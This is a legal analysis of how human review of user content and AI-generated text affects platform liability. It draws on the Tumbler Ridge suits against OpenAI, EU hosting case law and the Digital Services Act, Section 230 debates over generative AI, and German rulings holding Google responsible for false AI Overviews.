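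Suppose a chatbot company advertises that trained staff watch for signs of suicide, so a mother stops reading her son's chats. If the staff carelessly miss a warning and the boy harms himself, section 323 could support a claim. If the company had run the same review without telling anyone, the mother could not have relied on it, and a missed warning might have left her son no worse off than if nobody had looked. The rule therefore discourages firms from promising human oversight and doing it badly more than it discourages oversight itself. The rule would not help the dentist, because both sections concern physical harm.

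### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

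According to one of the complaints, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the first account for "gun violence activity and planning". The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators then read the conversations, decided that they posed a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the Canadian police. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports a further allegation that the company's public affairs team, led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies that Lehane was involved or that public relations played any part.

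OpenAI does not dispute that it considered contacting the police. According to Global News, it decided not to because the account's activity did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first suit in British Columbia in March, alleging that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" of the plan, as Fortune (2026) reported. Seven victims or their families sued in California in April, and 30 more people who were at the school sued there in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The provincial government filed its own suit in San Francisco in October.

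OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the cases on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, where most of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It also argues that it had no legal duty to warn the police, in a motion it filed weeks before an unredacted version became public on December 7, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026, *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警*).

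Four days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she allowed only narrow redactions of material such as instructions for making weapons. Neither this order nor the filings made public by December 8 settled whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

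California's Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. In the motion, OpenAI distinguishes itself from a psychotherapist and denies that it has any such special duty. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI adds that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

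A claim based on the Restatement would face other difficulties. Banning the account probably did not make an attack more likely than leaving it open would have, and neither the school nor the police could have relied on a review they did not know about. The plaintiffs might answer that OpenAI took on the job of assessing threats and did it badly. If Canadian law governs the case, the Restatement may not apply.

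Human review may have weakened OpenAI's defense in the Tumbler Ridge cases. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it had no duty to warn and that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it can deny a duty to warn just as well, but it is harder to deny knowledge because its staff had read the conversations and discussed calling the police. The plaintiffs' most damaging allegation is that trained investigators recognized the threat and managers overruled them, which they could not allege if no investigator had read the conversations.

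Without the investigators, OpenAI would still have had the automated flag in its records as some evidence of knowledge, but it would probably have been worse at telling real threats from fiction. The effect on other firms will depend on why a court finds a duty, if one does. If the duty arises because employees read the conversations, firms could have fewer people read them, or report far more users to the police to be safe. If it arises because a firm offers a chatbot to the public and can foresee this kind of harm, the firm could be liable for failing to look, and human review would become part of its defense.

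## Europe: losing protection by taking an active role or adopting content

In the United States, how much a reviewer's knowledge adds to a company's liability depends on whether the claim is for defamation, copyright infringement or negligence. The European Union has a single exemption for hosts that covers all three. A host can lose it by becoming too involved with users' material, or by knowing that an item is illegal and leaving it up. Having people check what users post makes both more likely. The EU added a protection for voluntary checks in 2022, and in December 2025 its highest court required online marketplaces to check some advertisements before publishing them.

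### One exemption and two ways to lose it

The exemption began as Article 14 of the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), with almost the same wording. Under the DSA's final text (Council of the European Union, 2022), a host is not liable for material it stores at a user's request if it does not actually know the material is illegal. To avoid damages, the host must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. A host that learns of illegal material keeps the exemption if it removes the material promptly.

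If a host plays an "active role" that gives it knowledge of or control over some material, it does not qualify for the exemption for that material. For a firm thinking of hiring reviewers, this is a more serious risk than a reviewer finding an illegal item, which the firm can delete to protect itself. If the review process itself amounts to an active role, deleting the item after a complaint does not protect the firm.

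Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make the host liable. The DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, leave that question to other EU or national law. A host without the exemption might still win a negligence case by showing that its reviewers were careful.

The exemption covers only material that users supply, so it fits the business-listing site's customer reviews and uploaded photographs much better than the summaries its language model writes. German courts have begun to rule on AI-written search answers, but the older European cases all concern material from users or advertisers.

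### From Google France to YouTube

The Court of Justice of the European Union introduced the active-role test in *Google France* (2010). Louis Vuitton and other trademark owners had sued Google for letting advertisers buy their brand names as search keywords. Google had allowed sellers of imitation goods to combine "Vuitton" with words such as "copy". The E-Commerce Directive's articles do not mention an active role, but the Court relied on a recital that describes exempt activities as "of a mere technical, automatic and passive nature". It asked whether Google's role was neutral, meaning that Google neither knew nor controlled what it stored.

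In *Google France*, the Court of Justice held that neither charging for advertisements nor matching keywords to searches made Google's role active. But it told the French courts to consider any part Google had played in writing the advertisements or choosing the keywords. It thus treated such help as a sign of control, much as American courts ask whether a website contributed to what makes a post unlawful.

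In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a marketplace plays an active role when it promotes particular offers or optimizes their presentation. The marketplace then loses the exemption "in the case of those data". If the listing site's staff improved 100 of its 100,000 user-written entries, the site would lose protection for those 100 but could keep it for the rest. *L'Oréal* therefore avoids the worst feature of the Prodigy ruling, in which checking some messages brought liability for all of them.

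The eBay judgment was less favorable to firms that investigate. The Court held that a host is aware of an illegal item if it knows facts from which "a diligent economic operator should have identified the illegality", including facts it discovers by investigating on its own initiative. A firm can therefore count as aware of an illegal item even if its reviewer carelessly failed to notice anything wrong. The US standard in Vimeo's case was more lenient because it depended on what would have been obvious to an employee without legal training.

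These two judgments left hosts unsure whether using software to search for illegal material would count as an active role. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), two cases about copyright infringement on YouTube and the file-hosting service Uploaded. It held that using technology to detect infringing videos is not an active role, because otherwise hosts that try to stop infringement would lose the exemption. It also held that automatic indexing and personalized recommendations do not by themselves give a host knowledge of specific illegal videos.

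The Court gave no similar assurance about human reviewers. It noted that YouTube did not create, select, view or monitor videos before upload, and it repeated this point when explaining why detection software did not make YouTube's role active. It also listed conduct that could make a platform an infringer in its own right, including taking part in selecting infringing content and failing to install the technology that a reasonably diligent operator would use.

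The Court was describing how the two companies worked, and it did not hold that they would have lost the exemption if employees had watched each upload. Its description is still the strongest evidence in its case law of a preference for software over people. A cautious lawyer could conclude that the safest arrangement is to install good filters and keep employees away from uploads until someone complains. In *The EU's system of knowledge-based liability*, Wilman (2021), a European Commission lawyer writing in a personal capacity, reads the case law as allowing a host to be active to some extent, though it draws few clear lines.

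### The recipe site that checked its recipes

German courts ask whether a host has adopted users' content as its own. In the leading case, *marions-kochbuch.de* (2009), the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided that a recipe site had adopted its users' recipes, partly because its editors checked them before publishing them.

The plaintiff photographed dishes for a cooking website he ran with his wife. Users of a larger site, Chefkoch, uploaded three of his pictures without permission. Chefkoch's editors published a recipe only after checking that it was correct and complete. They also looked for signs that a professional had taken the photographs.

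The BGH asked how the site would appear to an objective user in light of all the circumstances. Chefkoch put its chef's-hat logo on the recipes, and on the printed version the logo was much larger than the contributor's username. Recipes were the core of the site. Chefkoch required users to let it copy and pass on their material however it liked, and offered the material to other companies for commercial use. It also told users that its editors checked every recipe. Users could see that other users had written the recipes, but the BGH did not think this was enough to distance Chefkoch from the content.

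It is hard to tell how much the checking mattered on its own, because Chefkoch would have looked like a publisher even without it. A recipe site that dropped the logo and the resale rights but kept its editors would still be at risk. The BGH wrote that a site uses a work itself, for copyright purposes, when it releases users' uploads only after a check and then keeps them available.

Chefkoch's check of photographs resembles the quick look that did not count against LoopNet in the United States. Chefkoch argued that checking recipes carefully did not mean it checked the rights to photographs equally carefully. The BGH answered that Chefkoch did look at the photographs before releasing them and presented them no differently from the recipes.

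The editors' review helped make the site responsible for the photographs users uploaded. The BGH also held Chefkoch's managing directors liable, because they knew how the site worked and had not stopped it from publishing photographs that editors had reviewed without checking who owned them. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, Chefkoch's ban on uploading copyrighted material did not protect it, because it had not adequately checked the rights.

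The damages were small: €300 for three photographs. Suppose that one in 500 of the photographs a site approves belongs to somebody else (an invented figure), and that every owner sues and receives €100. Adoption then costs the site 20 cents per approved photograph, about the cost of half a minute of a reviewer's time. Legal fees and court orders against future infringements would add to this.

### Filters, flagged reviews and rewritten complaints

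The BGH later distinguished Chefkoch from sites that screen reviews for abuse. In 2015 it ruled on a hotel-review portal where a guest had complained of bedbugs. Software scanned each review for insults and for hotel owners praising their own hotels. Reviews that passed appeared automatically, and employees checked the flagged ones. The BGH held that the portal had neither adopted the review about bedbugs nor taken an active role, even though it calculated average scores from the reviews.

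In 2016 the BGH also found that the doctor-review portal Jameda had not adopted a patient's review. Unlike Chefkoch, Jameda did not check reviews for accuracy and completeness before publishing them. But the BGH held that once the doctor denied having treated the reviewer, Jameda had to forward the complaint to the reviewer and ask for details and evidence of the treatment. German law therefore requires a fairly demanding investigation after a complaint, which in practice a person will often have to do.

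The operator of a clinic-review portal handled a complaint differently and lost in 2017. A patient had blamed the clinic for a dangerous infection after surgery. When the clinic objected, the operator reworded parts of the review without asking the patient, kept the rest, and told the clinic what he had done. The BGH decided that he had made the remaining statements his own by choosing which to keep. He might have been safer if he had just passed on the complaint and then kept or deleted the whole review.

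Under these rulings, the listing site could use a filter for insults and have employees read the customer reviews it flags. Promising that its editors verify every review would be riskier. The dentist in the earlier example would benefit most from that verification, because a filter for insults will not flag a politely worded claim that she lost her license. The German rule therefore discourages checking for accuracy more than human review in general.

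### A moderated blog and a news site's comments

In the English case *Kaschke v Gray* (2010), Johanna Kaschke sued Alex Hilton over a blog post that another person had written on Labourhome, a political website Hilton ran. Users could publish posts there without his approval. Hilton asked the court to end the case early under the British version of the hosting exemption. Mr Justice Stadlen refused because Hilton sometimes corrected the spelling and grammar of posts on the home page and influenced which posts appeared there, which made it at least arguable that he had done more than store the disputed post.

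Stadlen's ruling did not make Hilton liable, and it concerned only his involvement with that post. He could have edited other parts of the website without losing the exemption for it. But the ruling meant that light editing could deprive a small website of an early and cheap victory, which is often what such a website needs most. Parliament dealt with moderation explicitly three years later, in section 5(12) of the Defamation Act 2013.

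The better-known *Delfi v Estonia* (2015) supports a different conclusion. Delfi, a large Estonian news site, published an article in 2006 about a ferry company that had damaged ice roads. About 20 of the 185 reader comments threatened or insulted the company's main shareholder. Delfi had a filter for obscene words and a button for reporting comments, and its staff occasionally removed comments on their own initiative. It deleted the 20 comments on the day the shareholder's lawyers complained, six weeks after they appeared. The Estonian courts still treated Delfi as a publisher and awarded him about €320.

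Delfi took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court. Its Grand Chamber found, by 15 votes to two, no violation of Delfi's freedom of expression. The judges emphasized that the comments were clearly unlawful and that Delfi was a commercial news site that invited comments and controlled them once posted. They expected Delfi to remove such comments promptly even if nobody complained. They did not decide whether Delfi qualified for the EU exemption, which the Estonian courts had already denied it.

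The judgment also records that Estonia's Supreme Court ruled against Delfi in June 2009 and that by October Delfi had announced a team of moderators to review comments after publication. In August 2009, readers had posted 190,000 comments, and the moderators had removed 15,000. At ten seconds each, reading every comment would have taken about 17 hours a day, or roughly two full-time shifts. The timing suggests that liability led Delfi to add human review, though it may have had other reasons.

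The cost model predicts this for a firm that is exposed to liability from the start. Delfi could not avoid responsibility by leaving the comments unread, so finding bad ones earlier could only help. The Strasbourg court limited the pressure on other sites in *MTE and Index.hu v Hungary* (2016), where it ruled for two websites over comments that were offensive but not hate speech.

### Article 7 and the item a reviewer misses

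When the European Commission proposed the DSA in December 2020, it said that the case law discouraged firms from looking for illegal material. *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions*, an article on the drafting of the law, reports that platforms, national authorities, researchers and civil society groups had told the Commission this. Some user groups, trade associations and creative-industry representatives worried that protecting voluntary checks would weaken platforms' responsibilities. Like the 2019 American statement of principles on Section 230, these were opinions about incentives, not measurements of how much less checking firms did.

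Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption "solely because" it looks for illegal content voluntarily, in good faith and diligently. The protection also covers measures a host takes to comply with the law. It applies whether people or software do the work. The recitals add that firms using software should take reasonable steps to keep its error rate as low as possible.

A European Parliament amendment would have protected voluntary measures only if they came with safeguards, including human oversight, but it failed, as *A Case Study of Judicial-Legislative Interactions* recounts. Under the amendment, a firm would have needed people to supervise its filters to rely on Article 7. Under the final text, a diligent firm can rely on Article 7 with or without human reviewers.

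Article 7 should weaken part of the reasoning against Chefkoch. Looking for signs of professional photography is a way to detect infringement, so a host should no longer lose its exemption for that check alone. Checking whether a recipe is correct has a different purpose, and Article 7 does not clearly cover it. It also would not protect a host whose moderators reject lawful posts because they are boring, as LiveJournal's did. The logo and the resale rights could still count against a site like Chefkoch.

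The larger gap in protection concerns knowledge of illegal content. The DSA's recitals confirm that a host can gain this knowledge through its own investigations, and it must then remove the content to keep the exemption. In *The Good Samaritan that wasn't* (Verfassungsblog, 2021), the legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy gives the example of a moderator who has learned to spot incitement to violence, finds none in a video and leaves it up without noticing that it is defamatory. A court might decide that the firm knew or should have known about the defamation.

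Section 230 would protect an American platform in that situation. Kuczerawy concludes that the European protection has little in common with Section 230, and expects hosts to remove more lawful material to be safe. She was writing about the Commission's draft, which mentioned good faith and diligence only in a recital. She also asked whether a host whose checks failed could still claim to have been diligent.

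In *Between preservation and clarification* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Wilman replies that diligence does not require a host to catch everything, and that a host that finds an illegal item can simply remove it. He adds that a host risks losing the exemption only over items whose illegality it can establish without a detailed legal examination. He takes that standard from what the Court of Justice said about complaints in the YouTube case and thinks it probably also applies to a host's own investigations.

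Wilman's point about removal doesn't answer Kuczerawy's example, because a moderator who hasn't noticed the defamation has no reason to remove the video. His point about clear illegality is more useful, because a moderator usually can't tell from a video whether a personal accusation in it is false. Watching the video therefore should not give the firm knowledge that it is unlawful.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the listing site hosts 100,000 customer reviews, of which 100 are obviously unlawful and 400 contain unlawful falsehoods that are hard to detect. Without human review, each of these 500 has a 0.1% chance of costing the site $50,000, so the site can expect to pay $25,000 in total. The site's human reviewers then catch and remove 95 of the obvious ones and 100 of the others. If Wilman is right, only the five obvious ones they miss become riskier. If each of those five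 carries a 1% chance, expected payments fall to $17,500. If courts instead treated the site as knowing about every unlawful item its reviewers had approved, all 305 remaining items would carry that 1% chance, and expected payments would rise to $152,500.

Wilman's reading fits the case law better, since the Court of Justice requires knowledge of specific illegal content and judges awareness by whether a diligent operator should have identified it. On that reading, review reduces the site's liability slightly, but by less than the $33,000 it costs in wages. A European site that declined to hire reviewers would therefore probably do so because of their cost.

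### Russmedia and the duty to check first

On August 1, 2018, someone posted an advertisement on the Romanian site publi24.ro that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number (SCL, *ECJ rules online marketplaces are responsible for personal data*, 2025). The site's owner, Russmedia, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. Russmedia's quick response would normally have been a good defense under the hosting exemption.

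The woman also sued under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. On December 2, 2025, the Grand Chamber of the Court of Justice ruled that Russmedia shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement, partly because its terms let it copy, modify and pass on what users posted, much as Chefkoch's had. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Data protection* (2025), the ruling means that before publishing an advertisement, a marketplace must check whether it contains sensitive data. If it does, the marketplace must verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent.

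PwC's *ECJ* explains that if neither is true, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless another GDPR exception applies, and that it can't use the hosting exemption to avoid these duties. Sensitive data includes information about a person's health or sex life, even when false. On the listing site, a customer review that described a named neighbor's dental surgery might qualify. A false claim that the dentist lost her license probably would not, so she would get less protection from *Russmedia* than the neighbor would.

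For the advertisements it covers, *Russmedia* reverses the incentive not to check. A marketplace that checks nothing is breaking the law, so it is exposed to liability from the start, as Delfi was. Article 7 of the DSA also reduces the risk of checking, because checks that EU law requires do not by themselves make a host's role active. But the Court asked for "appropriate technical and organisational measures" and did not say that a person must carry them out. A marketplace with millions of advertisements would probably use software to search for sensitive data and verify identities, and have employees handle only the doubtful cases. It could also ban whole categories of advertisements instead.

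The DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. The Court held that the GDPR duties do not amount to such a duty, although it is hard to see how a marketplace could find the sensitive advertisements without examining every advertisement. In *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces' Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025), Wilson Sonsini describes the ruling as a departure from long-standing case law. Greenberg Traurig, in *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR*, describes it as a combination of established principles but agrees that the consequences for platforms are large.

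Lawyers also disagree about how far the ruling extends. August Debouzy's *Toward a Two-Tier Liability Regime for Online Platforms* argues that it would very likely apply under the DSA, although the facts of the case predate that law. Woods (2025) notes doubts about whether it applies beyond situations like Russmedia's. A social network could argue that it has less control over posts than a marketplace has over classified ads. If courts rejected that argument, platforms would have to screen an enormous number of posts before publication, mostly with software.

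### India's "select or modify" condition

The DSA protects conduits, such as internet providers, only if they do not "select or modify the information contained in the transmission". Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act uses the same words and applies them to hosts too. Read literally, this condition would penalize both human pre-approval and editing.

The Delhi High Court interpreted the condition narrowly in *MySpace v Super Cassettes* (2016), a music company's copyright suit. MySpace's software changed the format of users' uploads and added advertisements to them. The court held that this did not modify the information, partly because the process was automatic and left the songs unchanged. MySpace would have had a weaker defense if an employee had picked songs for the home page or shortened them. Under rules the Indian government issued in 2021, voluntarily removing prohibited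 material does not breach the condition, but there is no similar protection when an employee approves or edits a post.

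## When AI output counts as the firm's own statement

The European and Indian rules protect firms that host material supplied by users, and a host can lose that protection by having people approve or edit the material. When a firm's own AI system writes the text, the firm may have no such protection to lose. If a court treats the output as the firm's own statement, the firm is responsible for it whether or not anyone reviewed it, so catching errors before publication reduces the number of possible lawsuits. In May 2026 a Munich court took this view of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above its search results. Several American judges have leaned toward the same view, but none of their rulings settles the question.

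Treating AI output as the firm's own statement removes only part of the penalty for checking it. Checking moved Prodigy into a stricter legal class, but it can't do that to a firm that already counts as the speaker, because speakers are in the strictest class. Checking can still lead someone at the firm to know or suspect that a statement is false, which can count against the firm wherever the victim has to prove fault.

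### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230(c)(1) does not protect a firm from liability for information it helped to create. A language model writes new sentences, so many legal experts regard a chatbot's output as the company's own speech, according to GZERO Media. Justice Gorsuch suggested the same at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, observing that AI "generates poetry" and polemics, which goes beyond choosing or analyzing what other people wrote.

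*Defamation by chatbot* (Baughman, 2026) reports that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI by February 2026. Baughman represents Robby Starbuck in his suit against Google, so she has an interest in whether courts do so. Her most persuasive argument is that extending it would leave no one to sue when a chatbot invents an accusation, because no person wrote it. Zeran could not sue AOL, but he could at least in theory have sued the person who posted the T-shirt advertisements.

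Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued the opposite in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools*. She compared ChatGPT to the snippets under Google's search results. The Sixth Circuit protected those snippets even though software assembles them, because the words come from other people's websites. In her view, ChatGPT also draws its words from the web and writes nothing until a user asks. In a reply to a reader, she conceded that the argument that ChatGPT remixes existing content was not her strongest, and said it was better to treat the user who writes the query as the creator.

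That works for a user who asks a chatbot to write a libelous poem about a neighbor, but it works badly for someone who types a man's name and "net worth" into Google and reads that he murdered three women. James Keene says this happened to people who searched for him.

Miers also predicted that without Section 230, AI companies might stop building guardrails, the filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. This applies the moderator's dilemma to chatbots, but the dilemma arises only if a company without guardrails is safer from lawsuits than a company with imperfect ones. If both are responsible for whatever their models write, guardrails reduce the number of claims. The technology policy scholar Matt Perault, whom Miers quotes, expected companies to narrow their products or pull them out of some states, which fits the incentives better.

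Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) take a position between these two in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* They think the answer depends on how the system produces its text. A system that only copies passages word for word closely resembles a search engine and is the most likely to keep Section 230 protection, but it could lose that protection by changing what a passage means. One such system, asked what to do during a seizure, quoted a medical website's list of what not to do.

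Many newer systems use retrieval, meaning they look up documents and write an answer based on them. Henderson and colleagues expect courts to protect what comes from the documents but not what the model adds. They think a model that only imitates text from the internet is unlikely to be protected in many cases, though it might be when it closely repeats its training data or a user's prompt.

To make a model safer, companies hire people to write good answers for it to learn from, or to rate the answers it gives. Henderson and colleagues think this oversight makes the company look more like the author of the output, whereas ratings from ordinary users might not. They call this a conundrum because the company's own feedback is technically safer. Users can corrupt a model that learns from them, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016.

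This would penalize human involvement in training even if nobody reviews individual answers. But on their own analysis, a general chatbot probably has little protection to lose. The conundrum matters more for a system that quotes other people. Suppose the listing site replaced its summaries with excerpts from customers' reviews and hired people to teach the software which excerpts to pick. A plaintiff could cite their work as evidence that the site had shaped the content. The site could answer that under *Batzel* and *Jones*, people can choose items directly without losing protection, so the added risk seems small.

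### American rulings so far

The most explicit ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, in which investors said that scam ads on Facebook and Instagram had led them to buy nearly worthless shares in a Chinese education company. Meta offers advertisers a tool, Advantage+ Creative, that uses generative AI to alter images and write new versions of an ad's text. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an ad about making 10% weekly returns, it added lines of its own, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?"

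On March 24, 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the language but that it was "still the creation of Meta", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, writing for the law firm Katten, call this conclusion unprecedented. On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread similar ads.

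Meta screens ads before they run, but it argued that it had not known about these because its screening relies heavily on software. Seeborg called the argument "confounding", since Meta itself had chosen to use software. He thought that if ads this absurd had passed the screening, a jury could infer that Meta knew they were fraudulent.

*Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026), a post on Tushnet's blog, objects that this "penalizes Meta for having automated review instead of no review". The objection has some force, though Seeborg accepted that in many cases the fact that an ad passed routine review would not prove knowledge. He also thought Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked its AI tool for an ad combining a celebrity, a secret chat room and impossible profits. On that theory, dropping the review would not have helped Meta.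 Replacing people with software would not have helped either, because Seeborg attributed knowledge to Meta in both cases.

Seeborg still dismissed the investors' suit, *Bouck*, on June 11. The argument that had defeated Section 230 turned the case into one about Meta's own false statements to people buying shares, and a 1998 federal law bars class actions of that kind under state law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits for the same reason in July, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog. The March ruling came before any evidence was exchanged, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that it does not bind other courts. The Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest had brought an earlier suit with a similar theory over fake cryptocurrency ads, and it had reached the evidence-gathering stage, according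 to American Banker.

The securities law that protected Meta would not protect the listing site from the dentist, because her claim would be for defamation. Section 230 has hardly come up in defamation suits over AI output. Google's motion to dismiss Starbuck's suit relied on damages, publication and actual malice. Adams records that Google assumed, for the purposes of the motion, that AI output can be defamatory. Quinn Emanuel's *Generative AI and Section 230* (April 2026) found that courts were deciding many suits over conversational AI under ordinary negligence, product liability and defamation rules. The shortage of rulings on Section 230 is therefore partly due to how the parties have chosen to argue.

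A case brought by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, could be a good test of the question. The company alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely said the state attorney general had sued it for deceptive sales practices. Customers canceled contracts, including one worth $150,000. Google tried to move the case from state to federal court but missed the deadline. It had 30 days from receiving a March 2025 letter that put Wolf River's claimed losses at $24.7 million, but it waited until June.

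A federal judge sent the case back to the state court in January 2026 for that reason alone, without ruling on Section 230. Eugene Volokh describes the decision in *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He thinks the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. If Google counts as the speaker and Wolf River has to prove only negligence, a jury could consider whether Google should have checked the output.

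A claim by Keene, a former FBI informant whose memoir became a television series, has got further in federal court in Chicago. In 2025, Google's AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence, in one instance for three murders, and cited a Wikipedia page that contained no such claim. Judge Thomas Durkin let most of his claim proceed on September 14, 2026, according to Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026). Google argued that readers could have followed the link and found the mistake. Durkin replied that a citation makes readers less likely to check, because it suggests that the answer summarizes a reliable source. A month later, Keene filed an amended complaint that added statements from as recently as late September.

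### The Munich judgment

The German case began with a similar fabrication. In January 2026, someone searched for a publisher's name together with the German word for a scam. Google's AI Overview answered that yes, the publisher was "known for dubious business practices", and connected it to companies that trap people in subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher or its parent company. Their lawyer complained to Google on February 2, first by letter and email and then through its online form. A search on February 10 produced much the same text.

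On May 28 the Munich Regional Court granted most of the injunction the two companies wanted, in case 26 O 869/26. The court gave three grounds, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The Overview used its own wording and structure, including headings and advice to readers. It also contained claims that appeared in none of its sources, which mattered most to the judges. Finally, the publishers would have no adequate remedy if Google were liable only for obvious violations after a complaint, as search engines are for their links, because no other website had made the false claims.

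The judges thus treated Google as the speaker without finding that anyone there had read the text. In the 2009 recipe-site case, users' photographs had counted as the site's own content partly because its editors checked them. A German firm that publishes its own AI's text can no longer count on keeping employees from reading it to avoid being treated as the speaker.

Google relied on a 2018 decision by the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH) that excused search engines from checking the pages they link to. The BGH reasoned that a search engine cannot investigate what strangers have written and that the internet would be unusable without search. The Munich court replied that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, and that Google could check an Overview against its sources without contacting anyone. It criticized Google for not showing that either the company or its AI had reviewed the statements.

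That criticism implies that a review by software might have counted. A program that compared each sentence with the cited pages would probably have caught this error, because none of those pages connected the publisher with the subscription companies. It would not have caught the listing site's error about the dentist, because the public record does list a disciplined dentist of that name. Catching that error would require comparing license numbers or addresses, which a person could do and a better program might be able to do. So the judgment gives firms a reason to check output, but no particular reason to have people do the checking.

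The judges gave human opinions more legal weight than generated ones. German law protects opinions more strongly than false statements of fact, and the court classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion. It still ruled against the remark, mainly because the remark rested on an invented connection to other companies. But the judges added that an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express anyone's conviction, so it counts for less when a court balances free speech against reputation. If an editor at the listing site read a model's harsh verdict on a restaurant, checked the facts behind it and agreed, the site could argue that the opinion was now the editor's and deserved full weight. No court has ruled on that argument, but accepting it would make human approval a legal advantage.

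The publishers also lost some points. They could not prove that a claim about their use of a debt collector was false, and the court considered the claim too mild to require Google to prove it true. Google has to pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats a banned claim. Removing the text did not prevent the injunction, because the model might generate it again.

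### Berlin, Frankfurt and the appeals

Four days later, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case. AI Overviews had named a company's perfumes alongside cheaper imitations and linked to the sellers. The court held that Google was not using the trademarks in its own advertising, because users would understand the text as a summary of search results. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) says the two courts viewed Google's role very differently. It prefers the Berlin view and warns that the Munich approach could encourage overly restrictive moderation.

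The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they appear. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) notes that the perfume texts largely stayed within the content of the search results, and that each statement had a supporting link. The trademark question was also narrower, because Google can be the author of a sentence about perfume without selling any. If the Berlin court had been considering a false accusation that appeared in none of the sources, its reasoning would have helped Google much less.

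On September 10, 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court accepted that a false AI Overview could be unlawful under competition law, but it dismissed a surgeon's claim because the Overview at issue was not false. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees the German courts converging, and also cites a September 2025 Hamburg ruling about a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm Higher Regional Court decision of May 12, 2026.

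Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). German law does not allow appeals to the BGH over interim injunctions, so this dispute cannot go beyond the Munich Higher Regional Court unless the parties start full proceedings. The Hamm court did allow an appeal to the BGH, which may therefore rule first on who is responsible for what an AI system writes.

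### What a firm does once it is the speaker

A firm is not always liable for AI output that counts as its own statement. German law requires fault for damages, but not for the injunction the Munich publishers wanted. The Munich court also did not decide whether Google has to check an Overview before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained. If a higher court decides that the duty begins with a complaint, a German firm could publish unchecked text until someone objects, although it would then have to investigate more thoroughly than a search engine does.

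In the United States, the fault rules can still favor firms that don't check their output for errors. Keene has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited public figure. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his argument for malice depends on three complaints he sent in 2025 and on private apologies he says he received. He must show what people at Google knew, even if Google is the author of the Overviews.

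Private people usually have to prove only negligence, so the effect on a firm depends on whom its errors harm. With the earlier invented figures for the listing site, review raised expected payments by $23,000 if all the false summaries concerned public figures, and cut them by about $201,000 if all concerned private people. Reviewers' wages were $33,000, so review pays for itself once about a quarter of the false summaries concern private people, or about 14% if reviewers reject everything they seriously doubt. Nearly all dentists and plumbers are private people, so the listing site would hire reviewers, though a site that summarizes celebrity news might not.

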